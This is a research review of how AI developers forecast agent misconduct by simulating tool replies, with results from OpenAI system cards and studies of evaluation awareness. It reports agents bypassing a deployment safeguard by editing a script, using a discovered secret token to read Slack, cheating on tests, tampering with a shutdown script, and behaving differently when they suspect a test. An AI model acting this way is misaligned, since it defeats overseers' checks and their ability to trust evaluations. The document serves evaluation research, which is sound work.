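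The 21-fold figure shouldn't be read as the error rate of invented tool replies, because it comes from chat, not coding agents, and a software mismatch could have changed the model's behaviour even if the tools had worked perfectly. It does show that an unnoticed difference in the test set-up can make a forecast miss almost all cases of a behaviour. In the same study, the simulation closely predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools. It forecast 198.2 of every 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 206.8, even though GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.0.

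The environment error persists. In its July card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Several errors in the misaligned group were too large for chance to explain. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, which is reassuring only if the earlier fault is gone.

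Prefix error was smaller in this study, but it may grow when a new model changes how people work. In the ChatGPT data, the real rates typically varied more over time within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may account for some of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations as prefixes.

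### The forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has used simulated tool replies in forecasts for four models. Its monitor grades each run from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and no simulated run has reached it.

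| Card, 2026 | Model | Judge | Realism win rate | Flags at severity 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.01% of runs, the same as GPT-5.4 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | More than GPT-5.5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 34 in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September, appendix | GPT-6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | 42 in 50,319 tasks, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

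The simulator in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had only the code and the original run, yet its win rate was almost as high as the 49.5% that Williams and colleagues later reached with all four aids. The comparison is imperfect because some of the recorded runs came from an early version of GPT-5.5. The original run should be an especially good guide for the simulator when the original agent and the simulated agent are nearly the same model.

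The July card used the same kind of mixture, with recorded runs from GPT-5.5 and an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The win rate of 42% is lower than the figures for GPT-5.5, even though the simulator had all four aids. This doesn't show that the simulator got worse, because the agent and the traffic had changed, and a newer judge may have been better at spotting simulations.

This card also contains the closest thing to a real-world check on a coding-agent forecast. The simulation predicted more severity-3 behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's internal use. The forecast evidently got the direction right, which helps a developer decide whether to release a model. But OpenAI's description gives no rates for the real traffic, and "similar" could include a large error. The early version was also already in internal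 use when it produced some of the recorded runs, so the forecast was not made before any deployment.

OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, each with at least one tool call and enough saved information to rebuild the conversation and workspace. Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result to support its claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received flags at severity 1 or 2 on fewer tasks (13.62%, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol), though it received more flags for searching for credentials.

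Running both models through the same simulator is sensible because if it doubled the rate of misconduct for both, the ratio between them would stay correct. That ratio is still quite uncertain because of chance. If the flags are treated as independent, the counts of 34 and 73 are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%. For GPT-6 Sol, the same calculation gives a range of about 6% to 57% around the reported 36%.

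These ranges don't account for errors that affect the two models differently. False successes, for example, would hide more of the less careful model's misconduct. The original runs may also resemble one model's habits more than the other's, so that the simulator invents more replies for one of them. The judge's win rate of 42.6% implies a distance of at least 0.074 between the simulated Astra runs and the original ones, more than a hundred times the share of tasks (0.063%) in which Astra received a severe flag. Much of that distance may come from harmless differences in style, especially since several models produced the original runs. But the judge test doesn't show that the replies were accurate in those few flagged tasks.

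The flags depend on the monitor. For the GPT-5.5 forecast, OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real transcripts it had labelled as severity 3, and the monitor gave them that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, the figure was 69%. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant kind of misconduct from the monitor's prompt, to imitate a new kind of failure, fewer than half of the severity-3 cases kept that grade.

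This matters for Astra because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed some misconduct. Astra was also more careful in other tests in OpenAI's card, including some that grade the agent's actions, so missed misconduct probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

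The strength of a run as evidence can depend on which replies it rests on. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to deploy an unreviewed branch of code. A safeguard allowed only the main branch to be deployed, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. If the script was in the rebuilt workspace, both the obstacle and the edit were real rather than simulated. In another case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The running service may well have been outside the workspace, and OpenAI does not say whether its real settings contained such a token. If the simulator invented the token, Astra might not have had the same opportunity in deployment.

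### New kinds of work and rare failures

Recorded traffic shows what people asked of earlier models, so it contains few examples of work that only a new model can sustain. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. The case illustrates the limits of recorded traffic, but it can't be counted as a failure of deployment simulation because the report doesn't say whether that method was among the evaluations. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix and length of runs in real deployment.

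The samples are also too small to measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its chat experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The coding samples are smaller still, and even with a perfect simulator and monitor, finding no severity-4 behaviour in 54,218 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not help with dangerous behaviour that no past conversation triggers.

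### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI assesses its own work here, since it selects the recorded traffic, runs the simulator, writes the grading instructions and measures what happens after release. It took some steps to make this assessment credible for its ChatGPT forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before the model's release, revised them after improving the simulation, and only then looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the analysis, and both corrections made their method look worse.

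In the corrected results, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did best in the categories whose real rate had changed by at least half, where a forecast matters most, beating that assumption in 8 of 11. After publishing its forecasts for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates.

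The registration covered only chat. A comparable test for coding agents would record the predicted rates before the model entered internal use, then publish them next to the rates in real traffic. The July card's remark about similar increases is much weaker evidence than such a test would provide.

Outside researchers can repeat part of the chat work. Williams and colleagues resampled 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. That is a respectable result for such old data, but they caution that public data would need separate validation for agents. To repeat the coding simulations, an outsider would need the employees' recorded runs, the matching copies of OpenAI's code, access to its internal services, and the models'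 full reasoning for the monitor to read.

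## Can the agent tell that the replies are not real, and does it act differently?

A forecast from simulated runs relies on the agent acting in the simulation as it would in real use. Even if every reply is accurate, the agent may recognise the test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words. Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. It is much less clear how often they notice without being asked, and how they respond when they do.

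### What gives a test away

Blocked requests can reveal a test because services are missing without explanation. In the report-job example, an agent on a machine with no network reads "could not resolve host" when it queries the status service. One such failure is ordinary, but if the package archive and the storage server are also unreachable, and the user hasn't mentioned an outage, the agent could reasonably conclude that someone has isolated the machine. The evidence is stronger in a resampled conversation, where the agent can read that the same service answered a few minutes earlier. A block that the agent would also meet in deployment, such as a list of permitted addresses, is much weaker evidence of a test. These are inferences about what a capable model could work out, and the experiments below do not measure how much suspicion a blocked request causes.

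Invented replies can be too tidy, too convenient or inconsistent. A real reports folder might contain abandoned drafts and forgotten copies, while a simulator may list five neatly named files. It may also produce a password file just when the agent needs a password. If an uploaded file disappears from the folder, the agent may guess that the program answering its calls did not record the upload.

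Many clues that reveal a test lie outside the tool replies. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found three such signs: test vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, its reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Improving the tool simulator would not remove those features.

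Tool replies may attract less suspicion than user messages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), researchers gave 15 models a hint about a preference, either in the user's message or in a tool reply. In their reasoning, the models treated the exchange as a test in 2.7% of cases when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a tool. The experiment does not show how models respond to replies that contradict each other.

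### Three measures of awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways, and each can miss something that the others would catch.

| Measure | What the researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Ask a model whether a transcript came from a test | Whether the agent would have wondered without the question |
| Stated awareness | Search the agent's reasoning for remarks about a test | Suspicion that the agent does not write down |
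| Paired comparison | Ask a judge which of two transcripts is real | What the agent itself noticed |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so later models may do better.

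Whether a model labels a transcript a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. On transcripts from a software-repair benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but chose it at least 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Li and colleagues therefore selected up to five questions for each model. They also found that 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts depended on which model had written them, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most realistic. Resampling up to nine messages at the end of a conversation did not remove this effect. If a classifier rates simulated runs as more test-like than real ones, the cause may therefore be the style of the model that wrote them and not the tool replies.

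Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to identify tests when asked as an upper limit on its ability to notice them unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed spontaneously. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The model also classifies a finished transcript, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has seen only the replies to the calls it has made so far.

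Stated awareness has the opposite weakness, because a model can register that it is in a test and write nothing about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a simple detector for each of six open-weight models, using the difference in internal activity between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the detector scored above 70% in every model, on the scale just described, at separating benchmark prompts from real user prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which outputs contained one.

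The experiment also involved no tools, and its benchmark prompts differed from the real ones in topic and style. The detector may have picked up some of those differences, although Heidari and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much. Even so, an agent may notice a test without ever mentioning it.

Rates of stated awareness also depend on what the researchers count. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment". In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) told their judge to flag only explicit recognition of an artificial test. The stricter rule suits coding agents better, because an agent that mentions a sandbox may only be describing its normal environment. Codex, for example, runs shell commands in a sandbox in ordinary use.

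Paired comparison produces the realism win rate, which OpenAI also used for its tool simulator. The judge sees each simulated transcript next to a real one, so it can't call everything a test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. But the win rate depends on which real transcripts the researchers use. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick harmful chats as the fakes, while Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate can therefore mean that the task is unusual, even if the simulation is good.

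### Real prompts and code in an invented setting

Kissane and colleagues did their study, published in March 2026, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used Petri, a tool in which one model (the auditor) tests another (the agent). The auditor writes the agent's system prompt, defines its tools, plays its user and invents the tools' replies. The auditor normally makes up the code too, so the agent may be working in an entirely invented setting.

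The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They then ran each of five scenarios ten times. In every scenario, the user asked the agent to fix a bug without changing the software tests, but one test had a condition that no fix could satisfy. The agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing that test. Sonnet 4.5 acted as auditor, agent and judge, and the judge compared each audit with 25 real coding sessions from one of the researchers.

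With the library, the average win rate over the 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the judge still identified the audit in about two of every three pairs. Real prompts and tool definitions raised the win rate substantially even without the codebases. Stated awareness also fell, and ratings of single transcripts improved. The gain was only slightly smaller when the library held code less relevant to the scenario.

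To find out what gave the audits away, the researchers took a single cheating scenario and had another model read the judge's reasoning in the pairs it got right. They looked for four signs:

- The setting was too clean.
- The user behaved unrealistically.
- The pressure on the agent seemed artificial.
- The tool results were inconsistent.

With the library, the judge called audits "too clean" much less often and mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, which the researchers think is because a real codebase makes the environment more complicated and harder for the auditor to track. They chose these four signs after skimming the judge's reasoning, so there may be others. An agent in the middle of a task may also notice different things from a judge comparing two transcripts.

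More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The rate rose slightly for the older Sonnet 3.7, a model known for cheating, but the error bars were large. The researchers call this a preliminary result and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested or really used. The experiment could not test this because the more realistic audits were still easy to spot.

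The library helped much less in a scenario where the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, learned that a new model was about to replace it and could tamper with the shutdown script. The researchers compared these audits with a mixture of real coding sessions and real chats, some of them harmful or unusual. The win rate was near 0% even with the library. When they rewrote the scenario as a long research project with a more natural interruption, the win rate rose to 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it. The task itself was the main sign of a test, so an evaluator studying such a rare, dramatic situation can't hide the test just by improving the tool replies.

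The team also tried rewinding an audit whenever the agent said it was in a test, then rewriting the message and sampling again. The agent mentioned being tested less often, but the team abandoned the approach. Such a filter could favour runs in which the agent suspects a test without saying so.

### Real traffic and traditional tests

Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by starting from requests that real users made. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2: classification, stated awareness, and metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The traditional tests in the table include SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and two alignment suites, one for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and one for cheating.

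| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Cheating tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests when asked. On SWE-bench, it classified every transcript as a test and reasoned about grading in 29% of runs, but it never stated that it was in an alignment test. The researchers had expected this last result because SWE-bench measures ability.

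The match between real and simulated traffic is encouraging, but it comes from ChatGPT conversations. Only the final turn of a simulated conversation is new, so the classifier reads much the same text in both. A coding agent may read hundreds of invented replies in that turn, so the figures are weak evidence of whether a tool simulator would be detectable over a long run.

The OpenAI card for GPT-5.6 Sol has more relevant evidence. A monitor that read the model's reasoning found a "vanishingly low" rate of metagaming in simulated internal coding work and a much higher rate on impossible coding tasks. The agent apparently thought little about oversight in the simulation, even though a judge comparing simulated and real runs could identify the simulated one more than half the time.

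This result covers only what the model wrote. On some evaluations, written metagaming became less common during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and OpenAI tracks this change because such reasoning may not stay visible. The low rate was also measured on ordinary work rebuilt from recorded runs. But in AISI's cyber test, where language models invented the whole outside world, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated.

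### Better behaviour or carelessness

An agent that believes evaluators are watching may ask for permission it would not seek in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. An agent that believes nothing is real may delete files or guess a password because it expects no harm, which makes it look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues warn of both effects, as does OpenAI.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide the clearest evidence that awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that changing a model's internal representation of a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained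 a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they deliberately trained the model to behave differently, their result does not show how common this behaviour is.

Evidence from models without such interventions is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who linked stated awareness to safer behaviour and more refusals, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that it had only a limited effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore behave no differently in them.

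The cheating results from Kissane and colleagues are the closest to invented tool replies. If suspicion had been keeping Sonnet 4.5 from cheating, more realistic audits should have produced more cheating, but they produced no clear increase. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 72.7 in the cheating tests and 0.08 in real traffic. But the monitor inferred this influence from the model's reasoning, and the ratings don't show whether it made the model's conduct better or worse.

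There is some experimental evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test, but it comes mostly from chat requests and altered models, and the size of this effect in ordinary agent tests is unknown. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

There is weaker evidence that agents act more carelessly when they think a system is simulated. Li and colleagues and OpenAI raise the possibility but don't test it. Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation are consistent with it, but other models had taken similar actions on the live internet. The Anthropic incidents show why the possibility matters. Models broke into real systems after being told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat any system they reached as part of the exercise.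 The prompts alone can't show whether that belief caused the break-ins.

Even if an agent rarely suspects that it is being tested, its suspicion can distort a forecast of rare misconduct. Suppose an agent would commit severe misconduct in 10 of 100,000 deployed runs, and suspects a test in 1,000 of 100,000 simulated runs.

| What happens in the 1,000 suspicious runs | Severe cases in the test |
|---|---|
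| Suspicion falls at random, and the agent behaves perfectly | About 10 |
| Suspicion falls at random, and the agent misbehaves carelessly in 5% of those runs | About 60 |
| They include 8 of the 10 runs that would go wrong, and the agent behaves perfectly | 2 |

An agent probably doesn't become suspicious at random. Sonnet 4.5 judged harmful and unusual transcripts less realistic even when they were real, so an agent may be most suspicious in the runs where misconduct is most likely. Good behaviour in a few suspicious runs could then hide most of the misconduct, and a low average rate of suspicion would not reveal this. If suspicion did arise at random, behaving better in those few runs would hardly change the amount of misconduct counted, though behaving carelessly could multiply it.

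### Convincing and still wrong

A reply is convincing if it looks like something the tool might return, but whether it is correct depends on the state of the real system, which neither the agent nor a realism judge can see. For example, the false "healthy" in the report job would not seem suspicious.

An audit can become harder to spot while its simulated replies become less consistent. In Kissane and colleagues' study, real codebases made the audits much harder to spot, but the judge cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. An evaluator who looked only at the win rate would have missed this possible decline in consistency.

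Forecasts from deployment simulation can also be wrong even when the simulated traffic looks real. A classifier rated simulated ChatGPT traffic almost exactly as natural as real traffic, but the same method underestimated calculator hacking about 21-fold. This seems to be mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The classifier checked transcripts for signs of a test, and a mismatch in the software that runs the model may not leave any.

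A correct reply can also look fake. Real systems sometimes contain a file called "passwords", and real users sometimes make dramatic requests. If an evaluator removes such details, the agent may become less suspicious, but it will no longer face the situation it would have met in deployment.

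## Which calls should be executed, replayed, invented or blocked?

An evaluator can handle different calls in the same test differently. In the report-job example, the evaluator could let the agent open the configuration file on a copy of the disk, replay a recorded reply to its status query, and block its attempt to upload a file. OpenAI's simulator mixes sources in this way. An evaluator who does the same needs a rule for choosing the source of each reply and has to work out what they can conclude from the run.

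### Comparing a call with the records

*Firefly* describes a rule of this kind. The researchers had a language model explore real MCP tools, and they stored every call with its reply. They then wrote tasks based on what the tools had returned, so each task has a recorded route to a known answer. One task asks which of two websites registered its domain first, and the recorded route looks up both domains. When an agent attempts a task offline, the simulator handles each call in these steps:

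1. Ordinary code looks for a recorded call with identical arguments. If there is one, the simulator returns the recorded reply unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the code passes the most similar recorded calls to a language model. If nothing similar exists, the agent gets an error.
3. If the language model judges the new call equivalent to a recorded one, for instance because only the plural form of a search term differs, the simulator returns the recorded reply.
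4. If the calls differ in a minor detail, such as a request for CSV where the recorded call asked for JSON, the language model writes a new reply based on the recorded ones.
5. If the new call differs in meaning from every recorded call it was compared with, the agent gets an error.

The researchers counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls by a 4-billion-parameter agent, tested at 16 stages of its training.

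| Closest recorded call | What the agent reads | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The recorded reply | 33.1% |
| Equivalent, in the language model's judgement | The recorded reply | 18.4% |
| Different in a minor detail | A generated reply | 13.8% |
| Different in meaning | An error | 34.7% |

The simulator answered 51.5% of all calls with byte-for-byte copies of real replies, or 78.9% if errors are excluded. The only error rate for the generated replies concerns their format. Of 5,270 replies in the JSON data format, 34 (0.65%) were malformed. A well-formed reply can still contain a wrong price or date, but the researchers did not measure how often that happened.

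When several recorded calls fit, the simulator gives priority to those from the current task's route. Many of the tools return changing data, such as weather or share prices, so this keeps the replies consistent with the day the task was made. An evaluator who resamples an old conversation has the same reason to prefer the original run over other records.

### Where the records run out

The researchers deliberately return errors for calls that are far from all the records. Because every task has a recorded solution, they reasoned that such calls were unlikely to be necessary and that an invented answer might reward a wrong step. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the recorded route, while in failed runs, 66.8% of calls departed from the records in a major way. The researchers conclude that the errors mostly affect calls that were wrong anyway.

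However, the simulator may have caused some of those failures, because it usually returns an error when a call departs from the records. The figures don't distinguish bad calls from good ones that nobody had recorded. But 13.8% of the calls in successful runs also departed in a major way, so a major departure did not always make a run fail.

The same rule has a serious weakness in a safety test, because the records contain only what earlier agents did. If an agent is the first to try another account's password, it gets an error, and the evaluator never sees what it would have done with access. So the calls most likely to get an error may be the ones the evaluator most wants to see.

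Some systems invent a reply instead. *ToolOmni* (2026) uses a log of real replies and switches to a trained simulator when no logged call matches. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) backs its travel-planning tools with more than 250,000 recorded results and a fallback for calls missing from the records. These designs let the agent continue after making a call that was never recorded, but the invented reply may mislead it.

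*Tokengeist* (2026), which studies attribution in recorded conversations, avoids the problem by keeping the model's calls equivalent to the recorded ones. The model writes up to eight versions of a call, and the system keeps the first that matches the recorded call, allowing for changes such as a different argument order or a close paraphrase. If none matches, the system uses the recorded call. The recorded reply therefore still fits, but in a safety test this method could discard the call that shows misconduct.

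Even an identical call may need a different reply if the state has changed. For example, listing a folder should give a different result after an upload. *Firefly* avoids this by excluding tools that remember earlier calls or require a login. Its filters also removed unclear and trivial tools, and kept 240 of roughly 3,000 servers. The status service in the report-job example would have been excluded because its reply depends on which account makes the call.

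### Knowing enough to invent

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tested a more careful way to handle calls that the records don't cover. Their simulator has access to a reference file, built from recorded runs, that describes the tools, the rules they seem to follow and the evidence for each rule. It also keeps a separate record of the current run's state. If that record has no entry for a file, the simulator treats the file's existence as unknown rather than assuming it is missing.

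The simulator also sorts the evidence it retrieves by how well it supports a claim about the tool's behavior. An old reply may support the claim, support it only weakly, or show only the format of a reply. For example, a recorded file listing shows what listings look like, but not which files exist in a different run.

To test the simulator, the researchers had an agent play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, once in the real game and once in a simulated version. They then replayed the moves from the simulated version in the real game. They did the same with SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory.

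| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in simulation | Success when the simulated moves were replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted language model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, simulator with reference file | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted language model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, simulator with reference file | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld run, the agent used a "put" command that the real game does not support. The prompted model returned that the object was in place, and every later reply was consistent with that false statement. The other simulator correctly returned that nothing had happened, and the agent found the valid command, "move".

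The 3% figure shows that nearly all the successes with the prompted model depended on something the real game would not have allowed. It does not mean that the agent would have failed 97% of the time in the real game, because the replay repeats a fixed list of moves, whereas an agent in the real game would have noticed the failed command and tried another. The games are small, closed worlds, and the reference file for ALFWorld came from 40 successful runs of the real game. Evaluators would rarely have such good records of a company's internal service, and even with the reference file, many of the SciWorld successes failed on replay.

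### Settings in testing software

Testers can already make some of these choices for each tool. In ADK, they can limit a prepared error or reply to calls with particular arguments, set its probability, and add a delay of up to two minutes. For example, a payment tool could decline one customer's card every time and fail at random on 20% of other calls, while a language model answers the rest. Using a fixed random seed makes the random failures repeatable. Google describes the feature as experimental.

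UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools*, the documentation for a commercial agent-building platform, describes a simpler choice between simulating a tool and calling the real one. Testers can supply example inputs and outputs for the simulation. The platform labels simulated runs in its logs and lets testers combine them with real runs in the same evaluation. The simulation feature is also in preview.

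Testers can also make a tool fail without removing it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents abstain when they should, keeps selected tools on the agent's list but makes them return errors, so the failure appears only when the agent calls them.

These settings apply to a tool, or to calls with certain arguments. They can't determine whether a recorded reply is still correct after everything the agent has done. The current release of *NovaFabric* gives more control over calls that no recorded reply fits. It sorts them by their possible effects, from none through reading and writing to effects on outside systems. It executes a call with possible effects only if the operator has permitted that class. It treats the effects of every MCP call as unknown. By default, the replay stops at the first mismatch and the system records it.

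Ending a replay at the first mismatch suits the software's main purpose of reproducing a recorded run, but a new agent would probably reach a mismatch early. The software reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so an evaluator still has to isolate the machine.

### What stopped runs leave unknown

When a run stops at a call that can't be answered, its outcome is unknown. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 runs, the agent misbehaves in 12 runs, another 200 stop at a blocked call, and the remaining 788 finish without misconduct. These counts don't determine how often the agent would have misbehaved if every call had received its deployment reply, because any of the 200 stopped runs might have ended in misconduct.

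If none of the 200 stopped runs would have ended in misconduct, the rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. If all of them would have, it is 212 in 1,000, or 21.2%. In general, with *n* runs, *m* cases of misconduct and *u* runs of unknown outcome, the rate lies between *m*/*n* and (*m* + *u*)/*n*. The range is as wide as the share of runs that stopped, here 20 percentage points.

This calculation assumes nothing about the stopped runs, but it assumes that the grader judged the other 800 correctly and that the replies in those runs did not lead the agent away from what it would have done in deployment. In particular, none of the 12 cases can be a reaction to a false error. The range also describes only these 1,000 runs. Allowing for chance in the choice of runs widens it to roughly 0.6% to 24%.

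More runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but if a fifth of 100,000 runs stopped at a block, the range would still be 20 points wide. If misconduct occurs in one run in a thousand, the range is ten times as wide as the misconduct rate even when only 1% of runs stop at a block.

Suppose the evaluator now invents replies so that the 200 runs can continue, and the agent misbehaves in 9 of them. The estimate becomes 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. This looks much more precise than a 20-point range, but the added precision depends entirely on the invented replies. The evaluator could instead trust only the replies that good records support. If those cover 150 of the runs, including 6 of the 9 with misconduct, the other 50 runs become unknown again, and the rate lies between 18 and 68 in 1,000.

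| Treatment of the 200 stopped runs | What it assumes about them | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | None would have gone wrong | 1.2% |
| Leave them out | They would have gone wrong as often as the other 800 | 1.5% |
| Treat them as unknown | Nothing | 1.2% to 21.2% |
| Continue all 200 with invented replies | The invented replies did not change how often the agent misbehaved | 2.1% |
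| Trust the replies in 150 and treat 50 as unknown | The replies in the 150 did not change how often the agent misbehaved | 1.8% to 6.8% |

Leaving out the stopped runs could make misconduct look less common than it is. Those runs stopped because the agent tried to reach an outside system, which is also where it could leak a file, so they could easily have a higher rate of misconduct than runs that never needed an outside system.

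Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses this trade-off for research that informs public policy. Weak assumptions usually produce a range, which people can accept even if they disagree about much else. A single number often requires assumptions that are harder to defend, and he argues that researchers are too willing to make them. The last row of the table is a reasonable compromise, because a reader who doubts the 150 replies can still use the wider range.

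Stopped runs can also distort a comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs*, compared an agent that read its full history with one that read shortened tool results. The test program ran one version first, and ran the other only if the first produced an answer within its limit of 12 requests. In the 15 pairs where both answered, each version was right 12 times. But in ten of the 27 pairs tested, the second run never took place. Across all 27, the shortened history could have produced between nine fewer correct answers and one more. Zhang examined only one series of tests, and a request limit stopped the runs, but blocked calls would distort a safety comparison in the same way if one agent reached outside systems more often than the other.

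The problem is very small when few runs are stopped. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 runs ended without a result after the agent repeatedly requested a tool it was not allowed to use. Counting that run as a success instead of a failure changed the estimated effect by only 0.42 percentage points, because its group had 240 runs.

### A procedure for each call

The studies suggest a procedure for answering calls. Each study supports part of it, but the procedure as a whole is inferred and has not been tested.

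1. Execute the call in a copy if the copy holds everything the reply depends on. This covers local files and programs, and any service that the evaluator has installed with its data.
2. Replay a recorded reply if the call is the same and nothing has happened that would change the answer. The agent's own actions during the test count here, as well as changes to the real system.
3. Invent a reply only if the evaluator can list the facts that determine it and say where each fact came from. A tool's specification is enough to get the format right, but seldom the content.
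4. Block the call if deployment would have blocked it, and return the same message. If the right reply is unknown, end the run and treat its outcome as unknown.
5. Record the source of every reply.
6. Repeat the runs that show misconduct, using other replies that the real system might have given.

An agent that receives an error can read it and carry on, but blocked agents sometimes search for credentials or make up results. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count that conduct in the rate. Ending the run avoids this problem. As a compromise, the evaluator can mark the first false error and let the run continue, but leave what follows out of any forecast.

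If most runs end at their first external request, the resulting range will be too wide to use. The evaluator can then use the log to find which service stopped the most runs and build a working copy of it, as Wang and colleagues did for Lark. One good copy may answer thousands of calls that would otherwise need invented replies.

A useful log entry contains the call, the reply and the source of the reply. For a replay, it also identifies the recorded call and its date. For an invented reply, it includes the facts the simulator had and the name of the model that wrote the reply. If the evaluator later learns that the status service was down on the day of the original conversation, they can use the log to find every run in which the agent read "healthy" and move those runs to the unknown group without repeating the whole test. Similarly, the system behind *AgentAbstain* keeps all calls and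 replies so that researchers can regrade old runs with a different judge.

The agent must not see these labels, because a reply marked "simulated" would reveal the test. Invented replies also have to be stored separately from real ones. Otherwise, a later run could replay an invented reply as if it were real.
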